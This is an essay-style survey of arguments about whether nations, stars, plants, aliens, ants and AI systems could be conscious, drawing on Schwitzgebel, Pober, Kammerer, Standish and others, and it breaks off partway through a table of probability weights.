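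David Chalmers suggested a different objection to Schwitzgebel, without endorsing it. Nearly all of a nation's cleverness may lie inside its citizens' heads. Suppose an anthead were controlled by two tiny people talking to each other in its hump. Its abilities would be theirs, so we would have little reason to suppose that there was a third mind. Schwitzgebel replies that the United States has 300 million people exchanging far more information than two could. He adds that a rabbit's ability to spot a snake may also lie mostly within one subsystem of its brain, which passes the result on to the rest. The rabbit example shows that a conscious being's abilities could lie mostly within its parts, but not that a nation is conscious.

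A materialist could instead insist on neurons. Block imagined organising the people of China so that their messages copied the workings of a brain, and thought it absurd to call the result conscious. But requiring neurons also excludes the supersquid. Searle avoids this problem by saying that anything with the brain's causal powers would qualify. As Schwitzgebel complains, though, Searle does not explain how to tell which things have those powers.

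### Can a conscious being have conscious parts?

The philosopher François Kammerer replied to Schwitzgebel in 2015 with a rule meant to exclude the nation but not the antheads. Schwitzgebel (2016) quotes the rule in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* and summarizes it, roughly, as saying that a large thing is not conscious if it acts as though it were conscious because it contains smaller beings who consciously think about it. Under this rule, the United States has no experience of its own, because diplomats and soldiers have to think about it to do their jobs. An anthead may have experience, because the insects in it know nothing about it.

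In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam stipulated a cruder rule of this kind, that nothing able to feel pain can have parts that feel pain. He wanted to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single thing in pain. Block objected that, under such a rule, a woman would lose consciousness if she inhaled a tiny conscious creature that took over the work of one of her neurons. Kammerer's rule avoids this result unless the creature has to think about her to do that work. It also fits what most people would say about a car and its driver, that the two together do not have a further mind. The car avoids obstacles because the driver is thinking about where it is going.

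Schwitzgebel objects that the rule leaves his main point intact. He cares about whether any group of people is conscious, and chose the United States only as the most plausible example. The rule permits conscious groups whose members do not need to think about the group. It might even permit a conscious United States, by which he means something like the residents together with their computers and other artefacts, but without the land. Citizens who think about the United States may have the government or the territory in mind instead, and the rule would not apply to those thoughts.

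He also objects that the rule makes a group's experience depend on its members' moods. Suppose Leo manages the video feeds through which a conscious group sees part of the Tonga Trench. On Monday, Leo does not know that the group exists. On Tuesday he finds out, and carries on as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and nearly stops, but continues because he doesn't want the group to lose its view. He now needs his thought about the group to do the job, so under Kammerer's rule the group stops seeing that part of the trench. On Thursday he cheers up and no longer needs the thought, so the group sees it again. The feeds, and what the group does and says about them, stay the same throughout.

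Kammerer could reply that the job never required the thought, since Leo did the same job on Monday without it. But if "require" is read that strictly, hardly any job requires conscious thought, because an unconscious substitute who behaved the same way could do it. The rule would then exclude almost nothing, and it would not exclude the United States.

Schwitzgebel also doubts that anyone has a reason to accept the rule apart from wanting to exclude conscious nations. Kammerer argues from simplicity that if citizens' thoughts explain what a nation does, we should not attribute thoughts to the nation too. But cells may explain what a person does, and we do not conclude that people have no thoughts. A group-level explanation can also be simpler. Saying that an army landed on a certain beach because it offered the clearest route to the capital is much shorter than listing the motives of every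 general and private.

Kammerer's idea is more convincing as a point about evidence. A nation's wars and speeches are weak evidence that it has experiences, because its citizens' plans and beliefs would produce them either way. This is true even if conscious beings can have conscious parts. The same doubt doesn't apply to people, because each of us knows our own experience at first hand and didn't get the idea of pain from a cell in our body.

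Better evidence would be an ability that accompanies experience in animals and that the nation has without its members planning or directing it. For example, the country as a whole might learn to avoid a certain kind of harm, and weigh it against different benefits as circumstances changed, without any official noticing the pattern. This evidence would be stronger if a theory well tested on people and animals implied that such groups are conscious. Schwitzgebel notes that few materialist theorists have discussed whether groups are literally conscious, and none in enough detail to settle the case of a particular nation. In his original paper, he was unsure whether he had given a reason to believe that the United States is conscious, challenged materialists to rule this out, or given a reason to distrust universal theories of mind.

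### The Sun and its fields

Nations at least collect information and act on it, whereas the case for the Sun starts from its physical structure. In *Is the Sun Conscious?* (2021), the biologist Rupert Sheldrake argues that self-organising systems at many levels of complexity, including stars and galaxies, may be conscious. According to IFLScience, he told Popular Mechanics that minds seem to be linked to physical systems through rhythmic electromagnetic fields, which occur in and around the Sun as well as in brains. He speculates that a conscious Sun might use flares and ejections of matter to regulate itself and the solar system, and might communicate with other stars.

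According to Closer To Truth, Sheldrake prefers to say that such systems have "minds" rather than consciousness, because these minds might be unconscious from our point of view. If so, the Sun could have a mind in his sense without feeling anything.

The link with fields comes from *electromagnetic field theories* of consciousness. Active neurons produce weak electric and magnetic fields, which reinforce one another when many neurons fire together. In the early 2000s, the geneticist Johnjoe McFadden and the neuroscientist Susan Pockett each proposed that experience belongs to the brain's field and not to the neurons. This might help with the binding problem, because the field at any point combines the effects of many neurons, bringing information spread across separate cells together in one physical thing. In McFadden's version, the conscious part of the field is the part that acts back on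 neurons and so influences what a person does and says. *The Actor Framework for artificial consciousness* (2025) identifies 21 field theories and draws possible indicators of basic experience from three that it treats as mature.

Experiments on slices of rat brain show that weak fields can slightly alter when neurons fire. So the brain's field could affect behaviour, but it could do so without having any experience.

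The Sun has strong and complicated fields. It is made of plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms, and currents in the plasma generate magnetism that rises and falls in a cycle of about 11 years. But the Sun is 1.39 million kilometres across, so even in empty space light would need about 4.6 seconds to travel that distance. Inside the Sun, matter scatters light so often that energy takes many thousands of years to escape. Slow magnetic disturbances, which resemble brain rhythms more than light does, travel as waves in the plasma, at very roughly 1,000 kilometres a second in the Sun's thin outer atmosphere.

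For comparison, suppose a nerve signal takes 15 milliseconds to cross a human brain. Some theorists associate awareness of a picture with a burst of widespread brain activity about 300 milliseconds after the picture appears. A signal could cross the brain about twenty times in that interval.

| Signal | One crossing | Twenty crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Nerve signal across a human brain | 15 milliseconds | 0.3 seconds |
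| Light over the Sun's diameter, in empty space | 4.6 seconds | 1.5 minutes |
| Magnetic wave over the same distance in the outer atmosphere | 23 minutes | 8 hours |
| Sound through the Sun's interior | 2 hours | 40 hours |

If the whole Sun had a single experience that depended on this much exchange between its parts, the experience would take minutes or days to form. That slowness does not rule the experience out. Schwitzgebel imagines planet-sized aliens whose thoughts take hours where ours take milliseconds. He uses them to question whether consciousness in general requires the fast, synchronised signalling that Andy Clark thinks it requires in us. If such an alien conversed sensibly, its slowness would be a poor reason to deny that it had experiences. But the conversation would be our evidence, and we have nothing comparable from the Sun.

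Astronomers can watch the Sun's flares, map the magnetic field at its surface and study its interior through its vibrations. They explain flares as energy released when twisted magnetic fields suddenly rearrange. This explanation does not involve goals, and we cannot tell from Sheldrake's suggestion how flares would differ if the Sun used them to regulate something.

The comparison with the brain also leaves out much of what the field theories propose. A brain's field carries information that neurons have gathered from the eyes, ears and body, and in McFadden's theory it also acts back on those neurons. Nobody has found anything in the Sun that supplies its field with information or responds to it as neurons do. If a rhythmic field were enough by itself, household wiring would be conscious too. Some panpsychists might accept that, but the Sun would then be no better a candidate than the wiring.

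Evidence for Sheldrake's suggestion would have to include solar activity that plasma physics does not predict. If flares regularly restored some condition in the solar system after a disturbance, and did so by different means when the usual one was blocked, that might be a reason to look further. It would be evidence of sophisticated behaviour, but it would support the claim that the sun has experiences only as much as such behaviour supports that claim for other candidates.

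### Stars that steer

The physicist Gregory Matloff claims that astronomers have already observed signs that stars have minds. *Star Consciousness* (Matloff, 2012) develops the idea from a talk about Olaf Stapledon, whose novel *Star Maker* features conscious stars. Matloff offered it as an alternative to dark matter, the unseen mass that astronomers use to explain why stars orbit their galaxies so fast.

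His main evidence is *Parenago's discontinuity*. According to Centauri Dreams' *How to Explain Unusual Stellar Acceleration?* (2021), cool stars, including the Sun, go round the centre of the galaxy faster than hot ones. The change in speed comes at a colour index of about 0.62. This index compares a star's brightness in blue and yellow-green light, and is higher for cooler, redder stars.

Matloff notes that cooler stars can contain simple molecules. In an abstract quoted on the blog Skeptophilia, he suggests that a universal "proto-consciousness field" might influence molecules through the Casimir effect, a small force from quantum fluctuations in empty space. A star with a mind might then change its course by emitting a jet of matter in one direction.

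Astronomers usually explain the discontinuity by age. Hot blue stars burn their fuel quickly, so the ones we see are young. Cool stars can last longer than the galaxy has existed, so a sample of them includes many old ones. Old stars have larger random speeds because gas clouds and spiral arms have deflected them from their original orbits over billions of years. Random speeds therefore increase from blue stars to yellow ones, as the share of old stars grows. Once stars are cool enough to live longer than the galaxy's disc has existed, every sample contains about the same mix of ages and the trend levels off. This explains the change near the colour of the Sun without appealing to molecules.

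Cool stars have larger random speeds, but it is doubtful that they move round the galaxy faster. Walter Dehnen and James Binney analysed data from the Hipparcos satellite in 1998 and found that cooler groups of stars lagged further behind the Sun. Standard theory predicts this, because stars with larger random speeds move round the galaxy more slowly on average. If Dehnen and Binney are right, the forward motion that Matloff attributes to volition does not exist. In *Probing Parenago* (2019), Matloff and Alex Tolley discuss a later analysis based on the much larger Gaia survey, and Tolley questions Matloff's interpretation.

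A star would also find it hard to steer. The Sun loses about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its mass each year in the solar wind, which leaves at about 400 kilometres a second. If it had sent all of that matter in one direction at today's rate for 4.6 billion years, its own speed would have changed by only

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 4.6 × 10⁹ × 400 ≈ 0.04 kilometres a second.

Average speeds differ between groups of stars by several kilometres a second, at least a hundred times as much. Ordinary stars would need powerful one-sided jets for very long periods to produce such differences, and astronomers should be able to see those jets. Many young stars do have jets, but these usually come in opposite pairs whose pushes largely cancel.

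Molecules are not a good criterion of consciousness either. Most of the Sun is too hot for them to form, and a cup of tea contains far more complex molecules than the Sun does. Any quantum contribution to chemical bonds is also present in the tea.

The evidence for volition would be stronger if a star changed course in a way that gravity and known gas flows could not explain, especially if it repeatedly avoided something harmful, such as a disruptive encounter with another star. A faster average speed for a whole class of stars, even if real, would not show that any of them did this.

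### Plants under ether

Plants are alive, sense their surroundings and respond to injury, so they are more like us than a star is. In 2023, the philosophers Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Paco Calvo argued that people leave plants out of debates about sentience because they wrongly think plant behaviour is inflexible and underestimate plants' electrical signalling. Calvo and other colleagues had earlier filmed climbing beans and reported that their shoots circled differently when a pole was nearby. But the pole might alter the light reaching a shoot, and the shoot could respond to that change without being conscious.

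Plants have no neurons, but many of their cells can produce *action potentials*, brief electrical pulses similar to those in nerves. A Venus flytrap uses them to catch insects. When an insect bends one of the trap's trigger hairs, a pulse spreads through the leaf and raises the level of calcium in its cells. One pulse does not raise the level enough to close the trap, and it soon falls again. A second touch within about half a minute pushes the calcium level past a threshold, and the trap closes. The trap therefore retains a trace of the first touch, but this requires only a fading chemical signal.

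Ken Yokawa and colleagues reported in 2018 that anaesthetics stopped movement in Venus flytraps, sundews, pea tendrils and the leaves of the sensitive plant *Mimosa*. Flytraps exposed to ether also stopped producing action potentials. The effects wore off when the anaesthetic was removed. The French physiologist Claude Bernard had shown in the nineteenth century that ether stops *Mimosa* leaves from folding.

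Ether stops a Venus flytrap from closing, but this hardly changes the probability that the plant is conscious. Anaesthetics act on cell membranes and on the channels that carry electrical signals through them. The trap needs those signals to close, so ether would stop it whether or not the plant had any experience. Andreas Draguhn, Jon Mallatt and David Robinson made a similar objection in 2021. Even in humans, a drug that stops movement does not always remove consciousness, and some patients have been awake but paralysed during surgery.

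The plant biologist Lincoln Taiz and colleagues argued in 2019 that plants neither have nor need consciousness. They relied on work by Todd Feinberg and Mallatt, who think that only vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods have brains complex enough for experience. This argument cannot persuade someone who doubts that experience requires a brain, because Feinberg and Mallatt started from animals.

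In 2021, Mallatt, Taiz and others gave reasons that depend less on having a brain. They argued that a plant's electrical signals serve immediate purposes, such as closing a trap or starting a response to a wound, and show no sign of combining information as a nervous system does. They also thought that plants react to stimuli but do not anticipate them. They proposed two markers of consciousness, advanced learning from the rewards and punishments that follow actions and detailed internal maps of the surroundings. Some animals have both, but nobody has shown that plants have either.

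This is a good reason to think that plants lack what most functionalist theories require. It does not refute biopsychism, the view that every living thing has experience, but that view does not depend on experiments with ether.

Evidence of learning would help the case for plants, but it is weak. Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported in 2016 that pea seedlings learned to grow towards the breeze from a fan after it had been paired with light, much as Pavlov's dogs learned to respond to a bell. Kasey Markel repeated the experiment in 2020 with more plants, measuring each one without knowing which treatment it had received, and could not reproduce the result. Mallatt and colleagues add that this simple kind of learning does not require consciousness.

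Finding in plants the markers that Birch's team used for crabs and octopuses would be more informative. For instance, a plant might accept more damage to reach a richer source of food and adjust that trade-off as it ran short of food, or it might learn a new action from its consequences. Researchers would need to repeat such findings and rule out simple chemical explanations. The findings would still be weaker evidence than the same findings in a crab, which has a nervous system.

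### Every theory has an absurd consequence

Schwitzgebel thinks that absurdity alone cannot settle whether a nation, a star or a plant is conscious, though many people would reject all three for that reason. In his view, every well-developed theory of how minds relate to the physical world has absurd consequences. He calls this *universal bizarreness*, and counts a claim as bizarre if most people without special training confidently believe it to be false.

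Materialist accounts of pain have consequences that are hard to accept. If pain requires a brain state like ours, an octopus probably feels none. If it requires only a state with the right causes and effects, then a large enough network of beer cans and wire, powered by windmills, could be in pain. If a state counts as pain when it usually has those causes and effects in the creature's species, then a tyrant could cure his own pain without any change to his body, by killing most of his fellow humans and leaving only those in whom the same brain state has different causes and effects.

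Dualists who believe in immaterial souls have to decide which creatures have them. If the soul is what has experiences and only humans have one, then dogs feel nothing. Giving everything a soul would include viruses. A sharp line among the animals might give souls to toads but not to frogs, while a blurred line would mean that some creatures half have a soul. Even Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher famous for defending common sense, attributed immaterial souls to vegetables, though Schwitzgebel cannot tell whether Reid thought vegetables were conscious. Idealism contradicts common sense in its basic claim that only minds exist.

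Schwitzgebel explains this pattern by suggesting that common sense is inconsistent. It rejects every available answer, although one of them must be true. He supports this with the history of philosophy and some worked examples, so a complete theory with no bizarre consequences could still refute him, and he invites readers to find one. Saying that nobody knows does not count, because that is not a theory.

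If he is right, even the true theory implies something most people would find absurd, so an absurd consequence is not enough to refute a theory.

But the true theory might be absurd about something else. For example, it might imply that a suitable network of beer cans would feel pain, but that no actual nation, star or plant feels anything. One of the thousand tickets in a raffle has to win, but that gives the holder of any particular ticket no reason to expect the prize. Similarly, learning that something bizarre must be true does not make it any more likely that the Sun is conscious than that some other bizarre claim is true. Schwitzgebel himself thinks we are not ordinarily justified in believing a bizarre claim without compelling evidence.

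## Would it be a coincidence if only creatures like us were conscious?

Suppose aliens without neurons land on Earth, build cities, hold concerts and write to us in good English. Most people would take them to be conscious, although no accepted theory implies it. In *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025), Schwitzgebel looks for an argument to justify this reaction. He rejects the idea that experience is the best explanation of such clever behaviour. People balance on two legs with little conscious thought, and computers beat chess champions without, he assumes, experiencing anything. A sceptic could likewise explain the aliens' cleverness without appealing to experience.

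He prefers to argue from coincidence. If intelligent beings have evolved many times in the universe, it would be a strange coincidence for us to be among the few that have experiences. This argument doesn't require a theory of consciousness, but it relies on an assumption about how much we can learn from our own case. Under a slightly different assumption, similar reasoning implies that ants feel nothing.

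### Rebuilding a brain in silicon

Whether the aliens could be conscious depends on the *substrate flexibility* of consciousness, the degree to which it can occur in different physical materials and structures. A cup, for example, can be made of glass or ceramic, but not air. A thing's substrate flexibility depends partly on how narrowly one describes it. Many materials would do for a corkscrew, but few would do for one that must be moulded plastic of a certain shape.

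Tom Cuda in 1985 and David Chalmers in the 1990s defended substrate flexibility with the *neural replacement argument*, in which silicon chips replace a woman's neurons one at a time. Each chip sends the signals that its neuron would have sent in every circumstance, so she keeps saying that she feels no different. If we trust people's reports of their experiences, we should trust hers, so a silicon brain can be conscious.

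McClelland objected that she would say this even if her experience had faded away. Rosa Cao, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Ned Block object to an earlier step, because they doubt that the laws of nature allow such a chip. *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, a 2026 working paper by Pober and Schwitzgebel, summarises their reasons. A neuron's membrane has tens of thousands of channels that respond to different chemicals. Nitric oxide drifts through the membrane and acts on structures inside the cell. Blood flow, neighbouring support cells and the exact length of each fibre also affect when a neuron fires, and some changes build up inside it long before they alter its signals. Anything that responded to all of this as a neuron does would probably have to be another living neuron.

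Pober and Schwitzgebel believe in substrate flexibility but find this convincing. They point out that it counts only against copying a *human* mind in silicon. Sanford (2026), in *Consciousness likely not unique to earthlings, paper says*, compares this to flight: bats and insects fly, though not as eagles do. Similarly, a system that could not have our kind of experience might have another kind.

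According to Pober and Schwitzgebel, Block takes the stricter view in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2026) that we are justified in attributing consciousness to something only if it resembles humans at the right level of functional or biological detail. This fits his "harder problem", since humans give us no evidence about beings that share our outward functions but not our tissue. If he is right, we have no grounds for calling the aliens conscious. The argument from coincidence is meant to supply grounds that don't depend on resemblance to humans.

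### A thousand clever species

Pober and Schwitzgebel argue from three premises:

1. At least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species exist at some time in the observable universe.
2. Their substrates differ substantially.
3. Some of those with different substrates are conscious.

A being is *behaviourally sophisticated* if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation at roughly the human level. This definition doesn't assume that the being feels anything. The observable universe has about a trillion galaxies, so a thousand such species would be one for every billion galaxies. In one survey, the median scientific estimate was more than one technological civilisation per galaxy at some point in its history. But some astrobiologists think we may be alone, in which case there would be no other species to compare ourselves with and no coincidence to explain.

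In the second premise, a substantial difference means different basic chemical building blocks. Life on Earth makes proteins from a standard set of 20 amino acids, but chemists calculate that about 10⁵⁴ sets are possible, and a partial search found thousands that match ours on some important properties. Silicon can form a far greater number of stable compounds in sulphuric acid, which forms clouds on Venus, than in water. Life in sulphuric acid might use silicon alongside carbon, although one analysis that Pober and Schwitzgebel cite calls life built on long chains of silicon "almost certainly impossible". A clever species would also need cells that send signals quickly and adapt to experience. Bacteria and plants already send signals without neurons, so Pober and Schwitzgebel see no reason why only our chemistry could provide such cells. Nobody has found life with a different chemistry,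 so this premise depends on what seems chemically possible and on the enormous number of places where such life could have arisen.

The third premise comes from the *Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, according to which being conscious does not make us special among behaviourally sophisticated beings. Without evidence to the contrary, cosmologists assume that we are not at the centre of the universe. Pober and Schwitzgebel think we should likewise assume that we are not among a lucky few with experiences. They give no exact threshold, but they would call us strikingly lucky if only 2 per cent of behaviourally sophisticated species were conscious, and less so if 20 per cent were. They therefore suppose that at least 20 per cent are, or 200 of the thousand.

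The 200 conscious species might all share our chemistry. Pober and Schwitzgebel reply that an important difference in function should separate conscious species from unconscious ones, and that we have no reason to expect such a difference between our chemistry and every other. They add that we should not assume our own substrate is special, but this nearly assumes the conclusion. A better answer is that if fewer than 200 of the thousand species share our chemistry, at least one of the conscious species must have a different one. Schwitzgebel used similar reasoning in *Neurons Aren't Special* (2024), where he assumed that only a small minority of clever species have neurons like ours in fine detail. However, 200 or more species might share our chemistry if it works so well that evolution keeps arriving at it.

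### Rocks, stars and computer chips

Copernican reasoning applies only where we have no evidence that we are different. We already know that we are more conscious than rocks, so Schwitzgebel and Pober exclude rocks from the comparison in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (2026). Their argument doesn't support the case for a conscious star or plant, because neither shows anything like human-level planning and conversation. It isn't evidence against them either, because Schwitzgebel and Pober treat sophisticated behaviour as enough to justify attributing consciousness by default, but do not claim that consciousness requires it.

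A nation is a harder case. It plans, negotiates and keeps treaties, so it may well meet the definition. Schwitzgebel and Pober defend what they call Default Liberalism, the view that we may attribute consciousness to any behaviourally sophisticated entity unless we have specific grounds for doubt. We have such grounds with a nation, because its citizens' thoughts already explain its treaties. We therefore can't attribute consciousness to it by default, but we haven't shown that it has no experience.

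The argument is also compatible with Seth's biological naturalism. Living things with a strange chemistry would still maintain themselves, so he could accept conscious aliens and still deny that computers are conscious. Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about computers. Pober thinks we should assume that a material cannot support consciousness until we have a reason to think it can, and that their argument gives no such reason for today's chips. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we allow consciousness outside our own biology, it is arbitrary to exclude silicon if it can support sufficiently sophisticated behaviour. Their shared premises don't settle this, because they support only the claim that some other substrates can be conscious, without specifying which.

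They suggest that a lower standard of behaviour would strengthen the argument. Suppose that vertebrates, octopuses and some insects are conscious, and that each galaxy has a million planets on which similarly capable creatures evolve. Across 10¹² galaxies, that makes 10¹⁸ planets, and it would be remarkable if every conscious creature on them had our chemistry. But the calculation assumes that these animals on Earth are conscious, so it gives no evidence that insects are.

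### Systems built to copy us

Schwitzgebel and Pober make an exception to the default for systems that people build to look or sound conscious. Their *mimicry argument* starts with monarch butterflies, which are poisonous and have markings that birds learn to avoid. Viceroy butterflies evolved similar markings because birds avoid anything that looks like a monarch. A monarch's markings are therefore good evidence that it is poisonous, but a viceroy's are not, because the birds' reaction would explain them whether or not the viceroy was poisonous.

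A toy that says "hello" works the same way. A person who says it usually means to greet someone. The toy makes the sound because its designers knew how children react to human greetings, so the sound gives no reason to think that the toy intends anything. Language models are more complicated. In the first stage of training, developers adjust a model until its output matches patterns in human writing. If people had written different things, the model would produce different things, even if the rest of the world were the same. The model therefore writes about feelings because people have written about theirs.

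Children also copy adults, but a hungry child asks for food because she is hungry. Later in training, developers also reward language models for correct answers and for reaching goals, which makes the models less like pure mimics. Schwitzgebel and Pober think mimicry still explains most of why current models sound like us. They accept that the argument would not apply to a system that learned mainly by acting in the world.

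The argument removes the inference from a mimic's behaviour to experience. We could therefore be justified in assuming that an alien is conscious but not in assuming the same of a robot that behaves in the same way, because we have a different explanation of the robot's behaviour. However, the argument does not show that mimics have no experiences. Some viceroys may be poisonous, and a machine might acquire a real ability, such as long-term memory, because that was the easiest way to act for years as if it had that ability.

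Machines may also be a problem for the Copernican Principle itself. If we know that some behaviourally sophisticated machines are unconscious, then we *are* special among behaviourally sophisticated things. Schwitzgebel and Pober suggest leaving mimics out of the comparison, assuming that they are rare in the universe, or remaining agnostic about whether they are conscious.

### Does our own case count as evidence?

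We can test the argument from coincidence with two simple hypotheses about a thousand clever species. On the first, half of them are conscious, and on the second, 2 per cent are. Neither specifies which species these are. If our species is a random draw from the thousand, its being conscious favours the first hypothesis by

0.5 ÷ 0.02 = 25 to 1.

Someone who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should now be about 96 per cent confident in the first.

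Vacchablogga's *Anthropic bias and the basis of consciousness* (2020) rejects a similar argument for functionalism. Only conscious beings can discover that they are conscious, so everyone who checks will find that they are, however few species are conscious. The chance of this result is therefore 1 on both hypotheses, and our own case is no evidence for either. Similarly, all observers find that their planet is habitable, but this doesn't show that most planets are.

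Schwitzgebel and Pober say that if an observer has to be conscious, we can't use the principle to infer whether aliens are conscious, because it compares us only with conscious beings. They suggest defining observers by their behaviour, so that unconscious species count too. This restores the ratio of 25 to 1, but it doesn't explain why we should think of ourselves as a random draw from that larger group. Vacchablogga points out a further difficulty, which is that an unconscious observer with the same functional organisation as a human would also believe it was conscious, so the belief would not distinguish it from us.

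Schwitzgebel had offered another reply in *The Copernican Principle of Consciousness* (2020), where he imagines a conscious species, the Unbiased Observers, watching a thousand technological species from a distance. If only humans among the thousand were conscious, the Observers would have to regard us as extraordinarily lucky. In *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* he gives such outsiders a consciousness detector. For them the ratio would be 25 to 1, because their detector could have given a negative result on Earth. But everyone already agrees that we would be unusual if few species were conscious. The dispute is over whether we can reason as the outsiders do, when we could never have got the negative result. In a comment below the 2020 post, Schwitzgebel acknowledges that reasoning about probability and one's own position is "pretty hairy" and might reveal problems with his argument.

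A better defence is that we have learned that *humans* are conscious, which is more specific than "some species is conscious" and was not guaranteed. Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, recommends stating evidence in this third-person form when testing theories about the physical world. If 2 per cent of species are conscious and every selection of conscious species is equally likely, only 2 per cent of the possible selections include humans. His method therefore seems to give 25 to 1 without assuming that anyone is a random draw.

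Imagine that a thousand people fall asleep and a machine wakes either 500 of them or 20, at random. If you wake up, you have good reason to think it woke 500, even though you could not have considered the question while asleep. Critics can reply that you existed before the machine chose and could have gone on sleeping. It is less clear that we could have been unconscious humans.

Even if the ratio is 25 to 1, it counts against a theory only if the theory leaves open whether humans are conscious. Someone who thinks that consciousness requires neurons like ours does not leave this open, so our being conscious is no evidence against her theory, but she must explain why she chose neurons. Suppose there are fifty equally plausible theories, each naming a different substrate that 2 per cent of species have. Before considering which species are conscious, we should give hers only a fiftieth of the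 credence that the fifty share. An independent reason to think that neurons matter would raise that share, and Schwitzgebel and Pober agree that such evidence could overturn their default.

The table compares the assumptions so far and adds one that reverses the result. It treats all the species as equally numerous.

| What we treat as evidence | Chance if 50% are conscious | Chance if 2% are conscious | Ratio |
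|---|---|---|---|
| A random species from the whole thousand is conscious | 0.5 | 0.02 | 25 to 1 |
| A random species from the conscious ones is conscious | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Humans are conscious, which neither hypothesis guarantees | 0.5 | 0.02 | 25 to 1 |
| A random species from the conscious ones is human, and both hypotheses guarantee that humans are conscious | 1/500 | 1/20 | 1 to 25 |

The last row is based on the assumption that we are less likely to find ourselves human if there are many other conscious species we might have belonged to. On that assumption, someone who began by giving the first hypothesis a probability of 50 per cent would now give it about 4 per cent. An argument about ants uses the same assumption.

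### Why are you not an ant?

Nick Bostrom's *self-sampling assumption* tells each of us to reason as if she were a random member of a *reference class*, the group of observers among whom she counts herself as typical. Suppose that this class contains all conscious beings, and that the world has about 2 × 10¹⁶ ants and 8 × 10⁹ humans. If ants are conscious, the chance of being human is at most

8 × 10⁹ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁶) = 4 × 10⁻⁷,

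or 1 in 2.5 million. Finding yourself human therefore looks like overwhelming evidence that ants are not conscious.

Standish (2008) develops this idea in *Ants are not Conscious* but notes that comparing population sizes alone could wrongly suggest that Chinese people are unconscious. He lives in Australia, and China has about fifty times as many people. He answers that about 80 per cent of people are not Chinese, so it is unsurprising that he is one of them. To avoid comparing himself with one hand-picked group, he asks how heavy a typical conscious animal would be.

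From studies of animal populations, he estimates that the number of animals of mass m falls in proportion to m^(−3/2). If every animal above a minimum mass m₀ is conscious, the chance of weighing more than 10 kilograms is

p = (10 kg ÷ m₀)^(−1/2).

A tiny worm weighs about a microgram, and 10 kilograms is 10¹⁰ times as much, so p is 1 ÷ √10¹⁰, or 10⁻⁵. If the smallest conscious animals are the size of ants, p is about 10⁻⁴. Standish also assumes that our mass is unlikely to be at the extreme end of the true range for conscious beings, which lets him convert p into a confidence of 1 − √p that the hypothesis is wrong. This is 99.7 per cent for worms and 99 per cent for ants. For mammals, the smallest of which weighs about 2 grams, it is only about 90 per cent, which he does not consider enough to reject the hypothesis. Strictly, his figure for ants is evidence against the claim that *every*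 animal of that size or larger is conscious, not against consciousness in ants in particular.

These results depend on who belongs in the reference class. If it contains only beings who can ask why they are the kind of creature they are, ants are outside it whether or not they are conscious, and their number is irrelevant. Standish mentions this option but chooses the widest class. Pruss (2017), in *An argument that insects are not conscious*, doubts the argument but worries that limiting the class to intelligent observers would be ad hoc. According to *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* (2013), the exact definition of the class is disputed, but it must contain at least everyone whose experience you could not tell apart from your own. A class limited to those observers would also exclude ants.

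Radford Neal makes the same complaint about the doomsday argument, which uses a person's place in the order of human births to predict that humanity will end fairly soon. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, he writes that the conclusion depends critically on which reference class one chooses. Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, adds that these classes don't correspond to anything physically real. We couldn't learn which class to use by observing ants, yet the choice determines whether the evidence against ants being conscious has a strength of 2.5 million to one or there is no such evidence at all.

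One could keep the wide class but give less weight to simpler minds. *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2017) proposes weighting by the amount of conscious experience instead of counting individuals. If we use the number of neurons as a rough stand-in, with 250,000 in each ant and 10¹¹ in each human, all ants have about 5 × 10²¹ and all humans about 8 × 10²⁰. The chance of being human then rises from 1 in 2.5 million to about 1 in 7, which is hardly surprising enough to count against conscious ants. But nobody has shown that the amount of experience is proportional to the number of neurons, so this replaces an arbitrary choice of class with an arbitrary choice of weights.

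Lacki argues that the whole procedure must be wrong, because it also supports solipsism, the idea that you are the only conscious being. Suppose you give solipsism one chance in a billion. About 10¹¹ people have ever lived, so if all of them were conscious, the chance of being you was 1 in 10¹¹. If solipsism is true, the chance was 1. Your credence in solipsism should then rise to about

10⁻⁹ ÷ (10⁻⁹ + 10⁻¹¹) ≈ 0.99.

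He traces the mistake to a false comparison with drawing lots. Suppose fish outnumber the eight billion humans by a hundred to one. Whether or not fish are conscious, all eight billion humans are, and all of them will notice that they are not fish. That observation is equally likely either way, so it isn't evidence about whether fish or ants are conscious. The comparison would work only if the number of conscious beings were fixed at eight billion, so that conscious fish took places from humans and left only about 80 million of us conscious.

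Some philosophers cancel the effect with a different rule, the *self-indication assumption*, which favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they imply. The hypothesis that ants are conscious then starts with an advantage of 2.5 million to 1, and finding that you are human exactly removes that advantage. Lacki objects that nobody should be so confident before examining any ants. His own third-person method avoids both extremes. It gives no evidence about ants, because humans are conscious under every hypothesis being compared, but it can still support the argument from coincidence when the hypotheses don't specify whether humans are conscious.

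Standish's reasoning would also count strongly against panpsychism. *Panpsychism and Ensemble Explanations* says that if panpsychism is true, the vast majority of conscious subjects are inanimate, so being a human rather than a particle would be an astonishing coincidence. Conscious stars would face the same objection, since there are far more stars than people. But conscious particles and stars, like conscious fish, would not take anyone's place, so our being human is not evidence against them.

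## How can one assign probabilities when no theory is established?

Someone who accepts no particular theory of consciousness can still have a credence about a particular candidate. She decides how likely she thinks each theory is, and how likely the candidate would be to be conscious if that theory were true. She then multiplies the two figures for each theory and adds up the results:

P(C) = P(T₁) × P(C | T₁) + P(T₂) × P(C | T₂) + …

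Here C is the claim that the candidate is conscious, and T₁, T₂ and so on are the theories. Her credences in the theories must add up to 1, so the list has to cover every possibility without overlaps.

### A star, theory by theory

The table works this out for a star. It uses invented weights, and someone else could reasonably choose very different ones.

| Theory | Credence in the theory | Chance that a star is conscious if the theory is true | Product |
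|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace theory | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Biological naturalism | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
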